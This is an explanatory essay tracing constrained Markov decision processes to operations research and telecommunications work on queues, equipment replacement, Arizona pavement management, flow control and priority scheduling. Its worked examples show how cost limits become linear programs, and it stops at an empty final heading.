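# Operations Research and Telecommunications Origins of Altman's "Constrained Markov Decision Processes"

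## Queues, controlled random systems and cost limits

A constrained Markov decision process models a system that changes partly by chance and partly under someone's control. The controller tries to minimize one long-run cost while keeping other costs under fixed limits. The model belongs to operations research, the mathematical study of how to run factories, stores, transport and networks well. It later became a common way to define safety for machines that learn.

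The usual reference for the constrained model is Eitan Altman's monograph *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Altman works on communication networks at INRIA, the French national institute for computer science. IEEE made him a fellow in 2010 for work on the analysis, optimisation and control of telecommunication networks, according to the CSAuthors page *Eitan Altman*, and the bibliography dblp lists papers of his from 2020 on packet drops and on sleep modes in 5G networks. The book also addresses network problems. Its publisher, Routledge, describes a single controller with several aims, such as less delay, less loss and more throughput. But little of the mathematics is specific to networks. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, uses the same model without the limits. Researchers who wanted a robot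 to earn reward while doing no more than a set amount of damage needed the version with limits, which Altman had already worked out at book length. Feinberg and Shwartz's *Introduction* to a handbook of the field also announces a chapter on reinforcement learning and, two chapters later, one by Altman on telecommunications.

### Packets waiting for one link

Data crosses the Internet in packets, short blocks of bits that each carry a destination address. At a switch, many streams of packets share one outgoing link, which sends at a fixed rate, and the packets come in bursts. MIT's *Communication Networks* (2012) reports measurements of wireless traffic in the course's lecture room, where the load could swing between nearly 20,000 bytes and nothing from one ten-millisecond window to the next. When packets come faster than the link can send them, the switch keeps the surplus in memory, in a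 queue. If the queue is full when a packet arrives, the switch drops the packet.

The arrival rate, λ, is the average number of packets that reach the queue per second. The service rate, μ, is the number the link sends per second when it is constantly busy. Delay is the time a packet spends waiting plus the time the link takes to send it. Loss is the share of arriving packets that the switch drops. Throughput is the rate at which packets get through, which equals λ(1 − loss).

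Little's law connects three averages:

average number present = throughput × average delay

In an MIT example of Little's law, 1,000 packets arrive each second, none are lost, and the queue holds 50 on average, so the average wait is 50/1,000 of a second, or 50 milliseconds. If the switch drops packets, the arrival rate includes only those that get in. *Delay Models in Data Networks*, by Bertsekas and Gallager, covers a system that turns customers away like this. With 1,000 arrivals a second, 5 per cent of them lost and 19 packets present on average, the average delay is 19/950 of a second, or 20 milliseconds. The law holds for any pattern of arrivals and any order of service, as long as the queue does not grow without limit and the averages converge.

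Little's law is useful for control because it lets a controller manage delay by monitoring the number of packets in the queue. A packet's delay is not known until the packet has left, but the controller can observe the number of packets present at any moment.

The law does not predict the delay. Doing so requires an assumption about how arrivals and packet lengths vary. In the simplest textbook case, arrivals are independent and random (a Poisson process), sending times follow an exponential distribution and the memory never fills. For this case, Bertsekas and Gallager derive an average delay of 1/(μ − λ), where μ is the rate at which the link can send packets and λ is the rate at which they arrive. A link that can send 1,000 packets a second then delays them by an average of 2 milliseconds when 500 arrive per second, 10 milliseconds when 900 arrive and 100 milliseconds when 990 arrive. The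 10% increase in traffic from 900 to 990 packets a second therefore multiplies the delay by ten. Choosing the memory size also involves a trade-off, because a bigger queue loses fewer packets but keeps them waiting longer. MIT's rule of thumb is to allow between a few tens of milliseconds and about 100 milliseconds of waiting.

### Choosing actions in a random system

A Markov decision process (MDP) models control one step at a time. It has a set of states x, a set of actions a that the controller may take in each state, and transition probabilities p(y | x, a), the chance that the next state is y after action a in state x. Each step also has a cost, c(x, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Feinberg and Shwartz date the theory to the 1950s and list inventory control and telecommunications protocols among its engineering uses.

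A radio link is a convenient example. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005), in *Robustness of policies in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a transmitter using more power is more likely to get its packet through, which shortens the delay. Suppose time runs in slots of one millisecond, a new packet arrives in half of the slots, and the memory holds up to 50 packets. The state x is the number of packets present. The action is either low power, with which a transmission succeeds six times in ten, or high power, with which it succeeds nine times in ten. These figures determine all the transition probabilities. The step cost can be c(x, a) = x, because Little's law converts the average number of packets present into a delay.

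A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions, such as "use high power whenever more than five packets are waiting". If the rule also uses a weighted coin toss to choose the power when exactly five are waiting, it is called a randomised policy.

The system runs on indefinitely, so a policy's costs have to be boiled down to one figure before anyone can compare it with another policy. There are two usual ways. The discounted cost gives less weight to later steps:

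C(π) = (1 − β) E^π [ c(x₁, a₁) + β c(x₂, a₂) + β² c(x₃, a₃) + … ]

Here E^π is the expectation, the average over all the ways chance may fall out when the controller follows π, and β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.99, a cost that comes 100 steps from now counts for about 37 per cent of the same cost today. The factor 1 − β only sets the scale: a steady charge of 1 per step gives a discounted cost of exactly 1. The other measure is the long-run average cost, which weights all steps equally:

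C(π) = limit, as n grows, of (1/n) E^π [ c(x₁, a₁) + … + c(xₙ, aₙ) ]

Costs from the first hour have no effect on this figure. That usually suits the owner of a switch that will run for years, but it makes the figure a poor measure of the damage done by a machine that may break something in that hour.

### Adding limits

Anyone who minimises delay alone on the radio link will transmit at full power all the time. The battery is the reason not to, and it enters as a limit. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP together with K further step costs d₁(x, a), …, d_K(x, a), which may be called cost signals, and K numbers V₁, …, V_K, their budgets. The problem is then:

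minimise C(π) subject to D_k(π) ≤ V_k for k = 1, …, K

Each D_k(π) has the same form as C(π), discounted or averaged, with d_k in place of c. On the radio link, d₁ could be the power used in a slot and V₁ the average power the battery can sustain, while d₂ could be the number of packets dropped. A minimum throughput can also be written this way, by counting each delivered packet as −1 and setting an upper limit on the total.

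Power and delay can also be combined into a single cost by multiplying power by a weight and adding the result to the delay. This gives an ordinary MDP, but someone must first decide how many milliseconds of delay a milliwatt is worth. Setting a limit on power avoids that decision, because solving the constrained problem also yields a weight, the Lagrange multiplier. This is the weight per unit of power at which an optimiser of the combined cost would just meet the power budget.

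Cost limits change how one finds the best policy. Dynamic programming, the classical method, works out the best action in each state from the value of what follows, and it needs a single objective. Feinberg and Shwartz explain that it usually cannot handle constraints directly and that linear programming (minimising a linear cost under linear constraints) suits these problems better. The limits also change the form of the best policy. If a fixed switching level of five packets exceeds the power limit and a level of six uses less power than allowed, the best policy may choose between the two at random. It may also depend on where the system starts, which is why Zadorojniy and Shwartz fix the starting distribution throughout.

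Every D_k is an expectation, so a policy can satisfy the limit even if some runs of the system exceed it. Suppose that 99 of every 100 short sessions on a link have an average delay of 10 milliseconds and the hundredth has an average delay of one second. The expected delay is 19.9 milliseconds, so the policy satisfies a limit of 20, but a system that runs only once, for a short time, has no assurance of staying within it. The guarantee is stronger for a system that runs for a very long time. Bertsekas and Gallager say that in almost every queue of practical interest, the average over time in a single history equals the expected value with probability one. A link that meets a long-run limit in expectation therefore also meets it in its own average over the years, even counting the periods of long delay.

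Someone must specify the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the step cost c, the functions d_k and the limits V_k before a constrained Markov decision problem can be solved. Feinberg and Shwartz introduce the limits as "given numbers". Zadorojniy and Shwartz's paper is about the limits, but it also takes them as already chosen and studies how much the best policy changes when a V_k changes slightly.

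Network engineers often knew where the limits V_k came from. In his survey *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks*, Altman describes ATM, one of the two most popular network architectures when he wrote. An ATM user could make a contract for the length of a session, under which the network guaranteed bounds on loss, delay, delay variation and throughput if the user kept to an agreed average and maximum sending rate. The limit V_k was a term in that contract. The Internet at the time offered "best effort" service, which had no guaranteed bounds.

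### Three ways to know a cost

Treating d_k as given means treating the cost as known, which can mean three different things: that people can count the event, that they agree on what cost to assign it, or that the number captures everything that matters about the harm. Any one of these can be true without the others.

An event is countable when two observers can follow the same procedure and get the same number, whatever else they disagree about. Packet loss, for example, is the number of packets sent minus the number received, divided by the number sent. Delay is the difference between two clock readings. Neither measurement requires an opinion on how bad it is to lose a packet or to wait. Counting insulting messages is different because somebody first has to judge whether each message is insulting.

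To assign a weight to a cost, people must agree on how much one unit of it matters relative to other things they want. Delay in milliseconds and power in milliwatts are both easy to measure, but no measurement gives the rate of exchange between them. Setting a limit V_k on the cost removes the need for that rate, but the parties must then agree on V_k. The cost function d_k can also reintroduce relative weights. An engineer who assigns a cost of 1 to every dropped packet treats losing a packet from a telephone call as equal to losing one from a file. The sender of the file can detect the loss and resend the packet with little harm, but a resent packet would arrive too late to be useful in the call.

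The last and strongest claim, that nothing else about the harm needs watching if the number stays under its limit, is false for average delay even on a single link. Bertsekas and Gallager compare two ways to carry several streams whose packets arrive at regular intervals. One gives each stream a fixed share of the link, and no packet waits behind another. The other merges the streams into one queue, which lowers the average delay but makes the waiting time vary from packet to packet. They conclude that fixed shares may be preferable where steady delay matters more than short delay, as it plausibly does to someone listening to a voice. An optimiser that minimised only average delay would always pick the merged queue. The ATM contract dealt with this by bounding delay variation separately, which in the notation above is one more d_k with its own V_k. Engineers could add this bound because delay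 variation, like delay, can be calculated from clock readings.

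## Machine replacement and road repair: limits on failure when failure has no agreed price

A breakdown is as easy to count as a lost packet, but it can be much harder to price. A machine that fails in service may spoil the batch it was working on or hurt the person running it, and its owner may have no money figure for either. Operations researchers faced this problem in the 1960s, when they used Markov decision processes to decide when to replace equipment that wears out. Some of them dealt with it by limiting how often the equipment could fail, in papers that began to appear more than thirty years before Altman's monograph.

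### A bound in place of a price

Cyrus Derman worked at Columbia University and at the Technion in Israel. In *Optimal Replacement and Maintenance Under Markovian Deterioration with Probability Bounds on Failure*, Derman (1963) considered a system that its owner inspects at regular intervals and classifies into one of a finite number of states. After each inspection the owner makes a maintenance or replacement decision, which affects the probability of each state at the next inspection. Replacing early wastes useful life, and replacing late risks a failure. Derman maximised the expected time between replacements while setting upper bounds on the probability that a replacement comes about through certain undesirable states, such as a breakdown. This method doesn't require a price for lost useful life or for failure, as minimising their total cost would. An owner can measure both the time between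 replacements and the frequency of failures from dated maintenance records. Derman took the bounds as given.

*Optimal Replacement Policies for a Ballistic Missile*, in the same issue of *Management Science*, takes the other approach. It compares policies by their total cost for each missile expected to be in working order, and treats maximum reliability as the special case that ignores the financial cost of maintenance. Derman's bound relies on knowing which items have failed, but in this paper nobody knows for certain whether a given missile is good or has failed. When failures can stay hidden, an owner who sets a bound on them also has to estimate their number, using a model of how missiles fail.

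### Shares of time as the unknowns

Bounds like Derman's are awkward for dynamic programming. Whether an owner can keep a worn machine running depends on how much of the failure allowance the policy uses in other states, so actions cannot be chosen one state at a time. Linear programming avoids this problem by choosing all the actions together. Klein (1962), in *Inspection—Maintenance—Replacement Schedules Under Markovian Deterioration*, had already formulated maintenance scheduling as a linear program. Derman and Klein (1965), in *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models*, did the same for problems that end after a fixed or random time, and pointed out that linear programming could then handle large numbers of side constraints that would be difficult to handle with dynamic programming.

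For a system that runs indefinitely, the unknowns in the linear program are the state-action frequencies. Write ρ(x, a) for the long-run share of periods in which the system is in state x and the controller takes action a. A policy's average cost is the cost of each state and action multiplied by the share of time spent there, added up over all of them. With the step costs c and d_k and the budgets V_k as before, the problem is to choose the shares so as to

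minimise Σ c(x, a) ρ(x, a)

subject to

Σₐ ρ(y, a) = Σₓ,ₐ p(y | x, a) ρ(x, a) for every state y

Σ ρ(x, a) = 1, and every ρ(x, a) ≥ 0

Σ d_k(x, a) ρ(x, a) ≤ V_k for k = 1, …, K

The first constraint requires the share of periods the system spends in state y, on the left, to equal the share of periods that lead into y, on the right. The second makes the shares sum to one. The last contains the budgets, and each new budget adds one line. Everything is linear in ρ, so standard software can solve the problem. Under the resulting policy, the controller in state x takes action a with probability ρ(x, a) divided by the total share of time spent in x. If two actions in the same state both have positive shares, the policy is randomised.

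Derman collected this material in his 1970 book, *Finite State Markovian Decision Processes*. Kallenberg (2013), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, recalls that a gap in the book's treatment of linear programming prompted the research for a doctoral thesis in the late 1970s. He describes the book's seventh chapter, on state-action frequencies and problems with constraints, as the starting point for the study of constrained MDPs. The chapter proves that the program above gives an optimal policy if every fixed, non-random rule leads the system into a single group of states, where it then circulates. A machine that is always eventually replaced meets this condition because it keeps returning to the new state.

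Other systems can get stuck in different groups of states depending on the policy. Derman and Veinott's *Constrained Markov Decision Chains* (1972) gave an algorithm that also covers these systems, for which the best policy may have to change over time. In one of Kallenberg's examples, a system that reaches a certain state stays there permanently, and the controller wants to maximize the expected share of time spent there without exceeding one half. The best policy moves a system out of a neighbouring state with probability 1/9 in the first period and makes no moves after that. If the controller used that probability every period, every such system would eventually cross over and the share would exceed the limit. Altman later extended the linear program to systems with infinitely many states.

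### One machine, three policies

A simple example illustrates the program with a machine that has three states: good, worn and failed. In each period, a good machine becomes worn with probability 0.2. The owner may replace a worn machine or keep it, and if the owner keeps it, it fails with probability 0.3. The owner must replace a failed machine. Replacement takes the current period, and the machine is good in the next.

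There are four shares to find: g for periods in which the machine is good, k for worn and kept, r for worn and replaced, and f for failed. The balance equations are

g = 0.8g + r + f

k + r = 0.2g + 0.7k

f = 0.3k

and the four shares add up to 1. The owner replaces the machine in a share R = r + f of all periods, so the average time between replacements is 1/R, and the longest time between replacements corresponds to the smallest R. The first equation gives g = 5R and the third gives k = 10f/3. Putting both into g + k + R = 1 leaves

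R = 1/6 − (5/9) f

Every policy for this machine lies on that line. If the owner always replaces a worn machine, f is zero and R is 1/6, or one replacement every 6 periods. If the owner always keeps it, every replacement follows a failure, so R and f are equal. Both are 3/28, with a replacement every 9.3 periods and a failed machine in 10.7 per cent of periods.

Suppose the owner will accept a failed machine in at most 5 per cent of periods. Neither fixed rule is right, since one breaks the limit and the other replaces the machine more often than the limit requires. Setting f = 0.05 gives R = 5/36, or an average of 7.2 periods between replacements. The remaining shares are k = 1/6 and r = 4/45, so in each period that the machine is worn, the owner should replace it with probability r/(k + r) = 8/23, or about 35 per cent.

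| Policy for a worn machine | Periods between replacements | Replacements per 1,000 periods | Failures per 1,000 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep | 9.3 | 107 | 107 |
| Replace with probability 8/23 | 7.2 | 139 | 50 |
| Always replace | 6 | 167 | 0 |

Kolesar (1967), in *Randomized Replacement Rules which Maximize the Expected Cycle Length of Equipment*, found the same kind of answer for machines with many levels of wear. If the equipment "ages", which roughly means that more wear brings more risk, the best policy under a limit on in-service failure is a randomised control limit rule. The owner keeps the machine while its wear is below a certain level, replaces it above that level, and chooses at random when wear is exactly at that level.

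The 5 per cent limit in the example applies to the share of periods with a failure, whereas Derman's bound applies to the share of replacements that follow a failure. Of the 139 replacements in 1,000 periods, 50 follow a failure, which is 36 per cent. A 5 per cent limit on that share would require a much stricter policy, with 6.2 periods between replacements. Both limits fit the linear program, but they divide the same count of failures by different totals, so a limit on failures needs to specify whether it is a share of periods or of replacements.

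An owner with fifteen of these machines could also avoid the coin toss by running seven until they fail and replacing the other eight as soon as they show wear. Across the fleet, machines then spend exactly 5 per cent of their time failed, and the average replacement rate is the same as before. But each of the seven spends 10.7 per cent of its time failed, so anyone who works at one of them faces about twice the stated limit. The owner can choose which machines are left to fail because the limit applies only to the fleet average.

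### The price that a limit implies

The line R = 1/6 − (5/9) f also gives the Lagrange multiplier. Allowing one more failure saves 5/9 of a replacement. Suppose the owner dropped the limit and charged λ replacements for the harm done by each failure, on top of the new machine that every failure requires. The total to minimise would be

R + λf = 1/6 + (λ − 5/9) f

If λ is below 5/9, more failures make the total smaller, so the owner should always keep a worn machine. If λ is above 5/9, the owner should always replace it. A policy with 5 per cent failures minimises the total only when λ is 5/9. If a new machine costs $9,000, an owner who chooses the 5 per cent limit is acting as though each failure does $5,000 of harm beyond the cost of the new machine, even if no one had that figure in mind.

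The implied price is only a rough guide to what the owner wants. Limits of 1 per cent and 10 per cent both give the same price of 5/9, because the trade-off on this machine is a straight line between the two fixed rules. For the same reason, the owner cannot recover the limit from the price alone. At λ = 5/9 all the policies cost the same, so an optimiser might settle on any failure rate from 0 to 10.7 per cent. On a machine with more levels of wear, the line would usually have several segments, and the price would rise in steps as the owner tightened the limit.

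In *Probability Bounds in Replacement Policies for Markov Systems*, Beja (1969), at Tel-Aviv University, modeled a replacement problem in which the precise costs are undefined. The owner knows only that a failure costs orders of magnitude more than a replacement and that all other costs are negligible by comparison. As in Derman's problem, the aim is the longest expected time between replacements. Beja's bound differs from Derman's in requiring that, whenever the owner decides against replacing the system, the average risk of failure over the rest of its service stay below a set level.

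Beja proved that the solution is unique and deterministic, and the three-state machine suggests why. A worn machine has a 0.3 chance of failing in each period the owner keeps it, however rarely the owner does so. A limit of 0.2 on that risk therefore rules out keeping a worn machine, even if the owner chooses at random whether to keep it. In Kolesar's model, by contrast, the limit applied to the whole cycle, so the owner could offset a risky decision with safe ones at other times.

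Beja then worked out the range of costs for which an ordinary minimum-cost calculation would lead to the same policy, and concluded that the two approaches appear to be essentially equivalent. On the three-state machine, replacing at the first sign of wear is the cheapest policy whenever the extra harm from a failure exceeds 5/9 of the cost of a replacement, so an owner does not need to decide whether a failure costs a hundred or a thousand times as much as a replacement.

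The owner in Beja's model can count failures and rank a failure as far worse than a replacement, which is enough to choose a policy. The owner can also check a limit against the price of failure it implies. Someone who says that a failure does as much harm as a hundred replacements, but accepts failures in 5 per cent of periods, is inconsistent. That limit implies that a failure does only 5/9 as much harm as a replacement, so either the limit is too loose or the stated harm is too high.

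### Arizona's roads

The best-known large application of these ideas to maintenance was in Arizona. *A Statewide Pavement Management System* (Golabi, Kulkarni and Way, 1982) describes a system for choosing maintenance for each mile of the state's 7,400-mile highway network. Golabi was at the University of Pittsburgh, Kulkarni at the consultancy Woodward-Clyde and Way at the Arizona Department of Transportation. Woodward-Clyde's final report to the department, *Development of a Network Optimization System* by Kulkarni, Golabi and colleagues, came out in 1980.

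In the retrospective *20/30 Hindsight*, Wang and Zaniewski (1996) describe a Markov process that models how traffic and weather wear the pavement down and how much it improves at different levels of funding. A linear program then finds the lowest total cost at which the department can keep the network at specified standards. In the terms used for the machine, the states are pavement conditions, the actions are kinds of repair, c is the department's spending and the standards are the budgets V_k. The word "budget" can mislead here, because the program minimises spending and sets limits on road condition.

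Much of road condition can be measured. Specialised crews survey every Arizona state highway, using special equipment and their own observation to record roughness in inches per mile, the extent of cracking and patching, rut depth, and friction (Arizona Auditor General, highlights of audit report 07-03). *A Markov Decision Modeling Approach to a Multi-Objective Maintenance Problem* (Golabi, 1983) lists the purposes of the pavement standards as public safety, comfort and protection of the money already invested in the highways, which are harder to measure. Managers set these standards instead of pricing crashes and uncomfortable journeys in dollars, and the model then calculated the minimum funds needed to meet them.

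Pavement condition is only part of what makes a road safe. A badly designed junction meets every pavement standard if its surface is smooth and unbroken. Arizona's standards suited a department whose job was to choose resurfacing work, but they would have been a poor definition of road safety in general.

Golabi and colleagues report that the system saved $14 million in fiscal year 1980–81, almost a third of the state's preservation budget, and forecast another $101 million in savings over the following four years. The system won a management science award in 1982. The savings figure comes from people who built the system or worked for the department that used it, and it relies on an estimate of what the state would have spent otherwise. It also depends on the road standards, because a department can always spend less by accepting worse roads. The $14 million is a gain in efficiency only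 to the extent that the roads stayed as good as they would have been under the old methods.

The Arizona approach made a network of this size manageable by tracking the fraction of the network that is in each condition and receives each repair. Medury and Madanat (2013), in *Incorporating Network Considerations into Pavement Management Systems*, show how quickly the number of possible states grows if a planner tracks every road separately. With eight possible conditions for each road, a network of five roads has 32,768 possible states and one of ten has more than a billion. Using fractions also makes a randomised policy practical, though such a policy looks odd for a single machine. "Resurface with probability 0.35" means resurfacing 35 per cent of the miles in that condition.

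A large network also makes a limit on an expected share more reliable in a single year. If each of 7,400 miles independently had a 5 per cent chance of being in poor condition, the state could expect 370 poor miles, and the actual figure would nearly always be within 60 of that. But roads in the same region share the same weather, so one hard winter could damage hundreds of miles. The state could then miss its standard by a wide margin that year while still meeting it in expectation.

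The shares do not determine which miles to repair. Medury and Madanat note that engineers must choose them by judgment or further calculation, and that the choice affects drivers. Closing one of four stretches of road blocks the whole route if they lie end to end, but leaves three open to traffic if they run side by side. The share of road under repair is the same in both cases, so no limit on the shares can prevent the worse one.

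Arizona eventually replaced the system for a related reason. Zaghloul, Helali and Bekheet (2006), in *Development and Implementation of Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT) Pavement Management System*, write that the probabilistic approach had been adequate for the department's original needs, but that the department now wanted software that also supported day-to-day maintenance and individual repair projects. The three worked for Stantec, which supplied the replacement. With the new software, planners can enter the available funds and look for the most effective programme of work, or enter the required road performance as a constraint and look for the lowest cost, as Arizona had done since the early 1980s.

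## Packet networks: limiting delay while carrying more traffic

The queue at a packet switch can change thousands of times a second, whereas road surfaces wear out over years. The switch's operator also faces a different trade-off, because accepting more traffic delivers more packets but makes each one wait longer. In the 1980s, engineers and mathematicians worked out how to carry as much traffic as possible while keeping average delay under a fixed limit, and how to divide one link between kinds of traffic with different needs. Several of them, including Altman, used linear programs like those for worn machines and roads.

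### Letting packets into the network

Flow control decides when a sender may put another packet into the network. In *Optimal flow control of a class of queueing networks in equilibrium* (1983), Lazar, then at Columbia University, looked for the control that maximizes throughput while keeping average delay within a preset bound. Lazar proved that a window does this by capping the number of packets sent but not yet acknowledged by the receiver. The sender transmits at the highest permitted rate until it reaches the cap, then stops until the number falls below it.

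The window size depends on the delay bound T, the highest load c that the sender may offer, and the speed of the network. A network of many links has no single speed, so Lazar used its Norton equivalent, a single queue whose service rate depends on how many packets are in it. It is named after a theorem in electrical engineering for replacing a complicated circuit with a simple one. Lazar (1983), in *The throughput time delay function of an M/M/1 queue*, gave the version for a single queue. "M/M/1" means one server with Poisson arrivals and exponential service times.

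To see how a window works, suppose packets arrive at a link as a Poisson process, averaging one per millisecond, and each takes an exponentially distributed time to send, also averaging one millisecond. With no control, the average queue would be infinite. With a window of N, the link refuses any packet that arrives when N are already present. In the long run, the queue must grow from n packets to n + 1 as often as it shrinks from n + 1 to n. Because the arrival and sending rates are equal, the queue spends the same share of time, 1/(N + 1), at every length from 0 to N.

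The link is idle only when the queue is empty, so throughput is N/(N + 1) packets per millisecond. The average number present is N/2. Little's law then gives the average delay:

(N/2) ÷ (N/(N + 1)) = (N + 1)/2 milliseconds

| Window | Throughput (packets per ms) | Average delay (ms) | Packets refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 2.5 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 3.0 | 17% |
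| 10 | 0.91 | 5.5 | 9% |

Increasing the window from five to ten raises throughput by 9 per cent and delay by 83 per cent. If the limit on average delay is 2.75 milliseconds, a window of four leaves some of the allowed delay unused, while a window of five exceeds the limit. The best rule lies between the two, admitting a fifth packet with probability 4/9 when four are present.

### Turning a delay limit into a linear constraint

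The linear program for a constrained Markov decision process works with shares of time, but average delay is an average over packets. Little's law connects the two, because it makes an average delay of at most T the same requirement as

average number present − T × throughput ≤ 0

Both terms on the left are sums over the shares of time, so the constraint is linear. In the earlier notation, the step cost d(x, a) is x − Tμ when x > 0 packets are present and zero when the queue is empty, and the budget V is zero.

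With μ = 1 and T = 2.75, the charge is −1.75 when one packet is present, −0.75 for two, 0.25 for three, 1.25 for four and 2.25 for five. The charge is negative for a short queue because the link is busy while few packets are waiting. Under a window of four, the queue spends equal time at each length from zero to four, and the charges add up to −1. This leaves room for some time with five packets present. Because the charge at five is 2.25, the total reaches zero when the queue spends 1/2.25, or 4/9, as much time there as at each shorter length. Admitting the fifth packet with probability 4/9 produces that ratio, and throughput is then 40/49, or about 0.816 packets per millisecond.

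No other admission rule gives this queue a shorter average length at the same throughput. Throughput is one minus the share of time the link is idle, so any rule with a throughput of 40/49 leaves the queue empty for 9/49 of the time. No rule can make the queue spend more time with n + 1 packets than with n, since arrivals come no faster than the link can send. The average queue is therefore shortest when the queue spends 9/49 of the time at each length from zero to four and the remaining 4/49 at length five. The window of four with a coin toss for the fifth packet produces exactly these shares.

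The result extends from this queue to networks of queues. Robertazzi and Lazar (1985), in *On the modeling and optimal flow control of the Jacksonian network*, proved that a window is optimal for a network of exponential queues with Poisson input. De Waal (1993), in *A Constrained Optimization Problem for a Processor Sharing Queue*, calls their work a well-known reference and notes that the optimal control randomises in exactly one state. In Moscow, Stolyar (1989), in *On optimal load control of a queueing network*, also found that a window is optimal under fairly general assumptions, with limits on the average time in the network, the average number of packets entering it, or both.

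Hordijk and Spieksma (1989), in *Constrained admission control to a queueing system*, studied which rewards and costs make such a simple rule optimal. They let the arrival and service rates depend on the number of jobs in the queue, and replaced throughput and delay with a general reward and a general cost under a limit. They gave conditions under which a threshold or thinning policy is optimal, and an efficient algorithm for computing it. A threshold policy admits every job until the queue reaches a set length, while a thinning policy admits an arriving job only with some probability. According to de Waal, their optimal policy also has to randomize in just one state.

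When several users share a network, a delay limit can apply to their traffic as a whole or to each user separately. Hsiao and Lazar (1990), in *Optimal flow control of multiclass queueing networks with partial information*, solved both versions by linear programming. One maximises the network's throughput under a limit on its average delay, and the other maximises each user's throughput under a limit on that user's average delay. The best control in both is of a window type. Bovopoulos and Lazar (1989), in *Decentralized Network Flow Control*, also compared a delay limit for all packets in the network with a separate limit for each class of packets. The difference matters to a user with little traffic, whose delays barely affect the network's average. If that user sends one packet in a hundred, and those packets are delayed ten times as long as everyone else's on average, the network's average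 delay rises by only 9 per cent.

A limit on delay inside the network does not cover the time a packet spends at the sender, waiting for the window to open. In the example, the link refuses about 18 per cent of arriving packets. If the senders keep these packets and try again, part of the waiting moves from the network to the senders. This may still help everyone else by keeping the network's queues short, but a person waiting for a file experiences both delays.

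### Sharing one link between voice and data

Altman points out that all calls in the telephone network needed the same performance. A network that carries voice, video and data together has to meet different requirements on the same links. One way to do this is to choose which kind of packet to send first.

When there are no limits, the μc rule minimises the total cost of waiting. Suppose each waiting packet of class k costs c_k per time slot, and a packet in service finishes within the slot with probability μ_k. Serving class k for one slot removes an average of μ_k packets, which saves an average of μ_k c_k in each later slot. The rule serves the class with the largest μ_k c_k first. For example, μ_k c_k is 1.5 for a packet that costs 3 per slot and finishes with probability 0.5, and 1.8 for one that costs 2 and finishes with probability 0.9. The second packet goes first even though it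 costs less to keep waiting.

Nain and Ross (1986), in *Optimal priority assignment with hard constraint*, added a limit on the average queue length of one class of customers, and minimised a weighted sum of the average queues of all the others. They proved that the best policy is a fixed order of priority with some randomisation, which leaves only one number to calculate. The paper came out of INRIA, where Altman later worked. De Waal also describes another paper by Nain and Ross, about Poisson streams sharing one communication channel. There the limit is on average delay, and the best policy is a randomised form of the μc rule.

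The Lagrange multiplier explains why the answer takes this form. Replacing the limit with a penalty λ for each waiting packet of the limited class gives a problem that the μc rule can solve. The limited class goes last when λ is low, and moves up the order as λ rises and its score passes those of the other classes one at a time. If one position leaves its queue too long and the next makes it shorter than necessary, the right λ is the one at which the limited class ties with the class it would pass. Both orders are then optimal for the penalized problem, and a mixture of the two can meet the limit exactly.

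Suppose that voice and data packets share a link, and that each kind arrives at an average rate of 0.4 per millisecond. Sending a packet takes an exponentially distributed time that averages one millisecond. One kind has preemptive priority, meaning that its packets interrupt the sending of the other kind when they arrive. The favoured packets therefore wait only for each other, and there are 0.4/(1 − 0.4), or 0.67, of them on average. Voice and data together form an ordinary queue with 0.8 arrivals per millisecond, which holds 0.8/(1 − 0.8), or 4, packets on average. An average of 3.33 of these are therefore packets without priority.

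Suppose the operator wants the smallest data queue that keeps the average number of voice packets at or below 1. Permanent priority for voice gives 0.67 and is stricter than necessary. Permanent priority for data gives 3.33. If voice has priority for a share s of the time, the limit requires

0.67s + 3.33(1 − s) = 1

so s is 7/8. The average data queue is then 3 packets. By Little's law, the average delay is 2.5 milliseconds for voice and 7.5 for data.

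The average total stays at 4 packets whichever kind goes first, as long as the link never idles while packets are waiting. Taking one packet off the average voice queue adds one to the average data queue, so the Lagrange multiplier is 1. An operator who sets this limit is giving equal weight to a waiting voice packet and a waiting data packet. As with the three-state machine, other limits give the same multiplier, here any limit between 0.67 and 3.33. Changing priorities cannot meet a voice limit of 0.5, so the operator would need a faster link or would have to refuse some calls.

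The constant total also illustrates the difference between a limit for the whole network and a limit for each user. The average delay over all packets is always 4/0.8, or 5 milliseconds, whether the average for voice packets is 1.7 milliseconds or 8.3.

### Taking turns between priority orders

Nain and Ross's policy makes some choices at random. Altman and Shwartz, both then at the Technion in Israel, instead used time sharing in *Optimal priority assignment* (1989). The controller follows one fixed priority order for a while and then switches to another. They calculated each order's share of the time by linear programming.

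Altman and Shwartz (1991), in *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies*, describe the general method. The controller picks a state to which the system keeps returning, and each cycle runs from one visit to the next. It uses one policy throughout each cycle and gives each policy a set share of the cycles in the long run. For a link, the natural choice is the state with no packets left. The operator in the example could give priority to voice for seven cycles and to data for the eighth, then start again. This requires only a counter, and the long-run averages match those of a randomised policy.

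The share of cycles that use a policy can differ from the share of time it is in use, because the average cycle length can depend on the policy. In the flow-control example, the operator could avoid the coin toss by using a window of five in 4/9 of the cycles and a window of four in the rest. A cycle lasts 6 milliseconds on average with the larger window and 5 with the smaller one, so the larger window is in use for 24/49 of the time, or 49 per cent. Altman and Shwartz's general formula weights each policy by its average cycle length. For priority orders the weights are equal, because changing the order does not change when the link runs out of work.

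This makes the linear program small. With K classes there are K! fixed priority orders, which is 2 for two classes and 120 for five. Write α_i for the share of cycles that use order i, C(i) for its average cost and D_k(i) for its value on the k-th limited quantity. The program is

minimise Σ α_i C(i) subject to Σ α_i D_k(i) ≤ V_k for every k, Σ α_i = 1 and every α_i ≥ 0

The costs can be any non-negative weighted sums of the average queues. A program written directly in state-action frequencies would have infinitely many unknowns, because the queues have no maximum length. Some optimal solution uses at most one more priority order than there are limits, so a single limit on voice requires at most two orders, however many classes share the link.

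The linear program compares only mixtures of fixed orders, so Altman and Shwartz had to prove that no other policy does better. They already knew that, for any policy in a broad class, some mixture keeps every queue at least as short on average. That class includes the stationary policies, which apply the same rule, possibly randomised, whenever the system is in a given state. They then proved that no policy, even one that uses the whole history of the queue, does better on the constrained problem than the best stationary ones. The mixture from the linear program is therefore optimal among all policies, provided that the link can keep up with its load and arrivals are not too irregular.

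### A "hard constraint" that a queue may exceed

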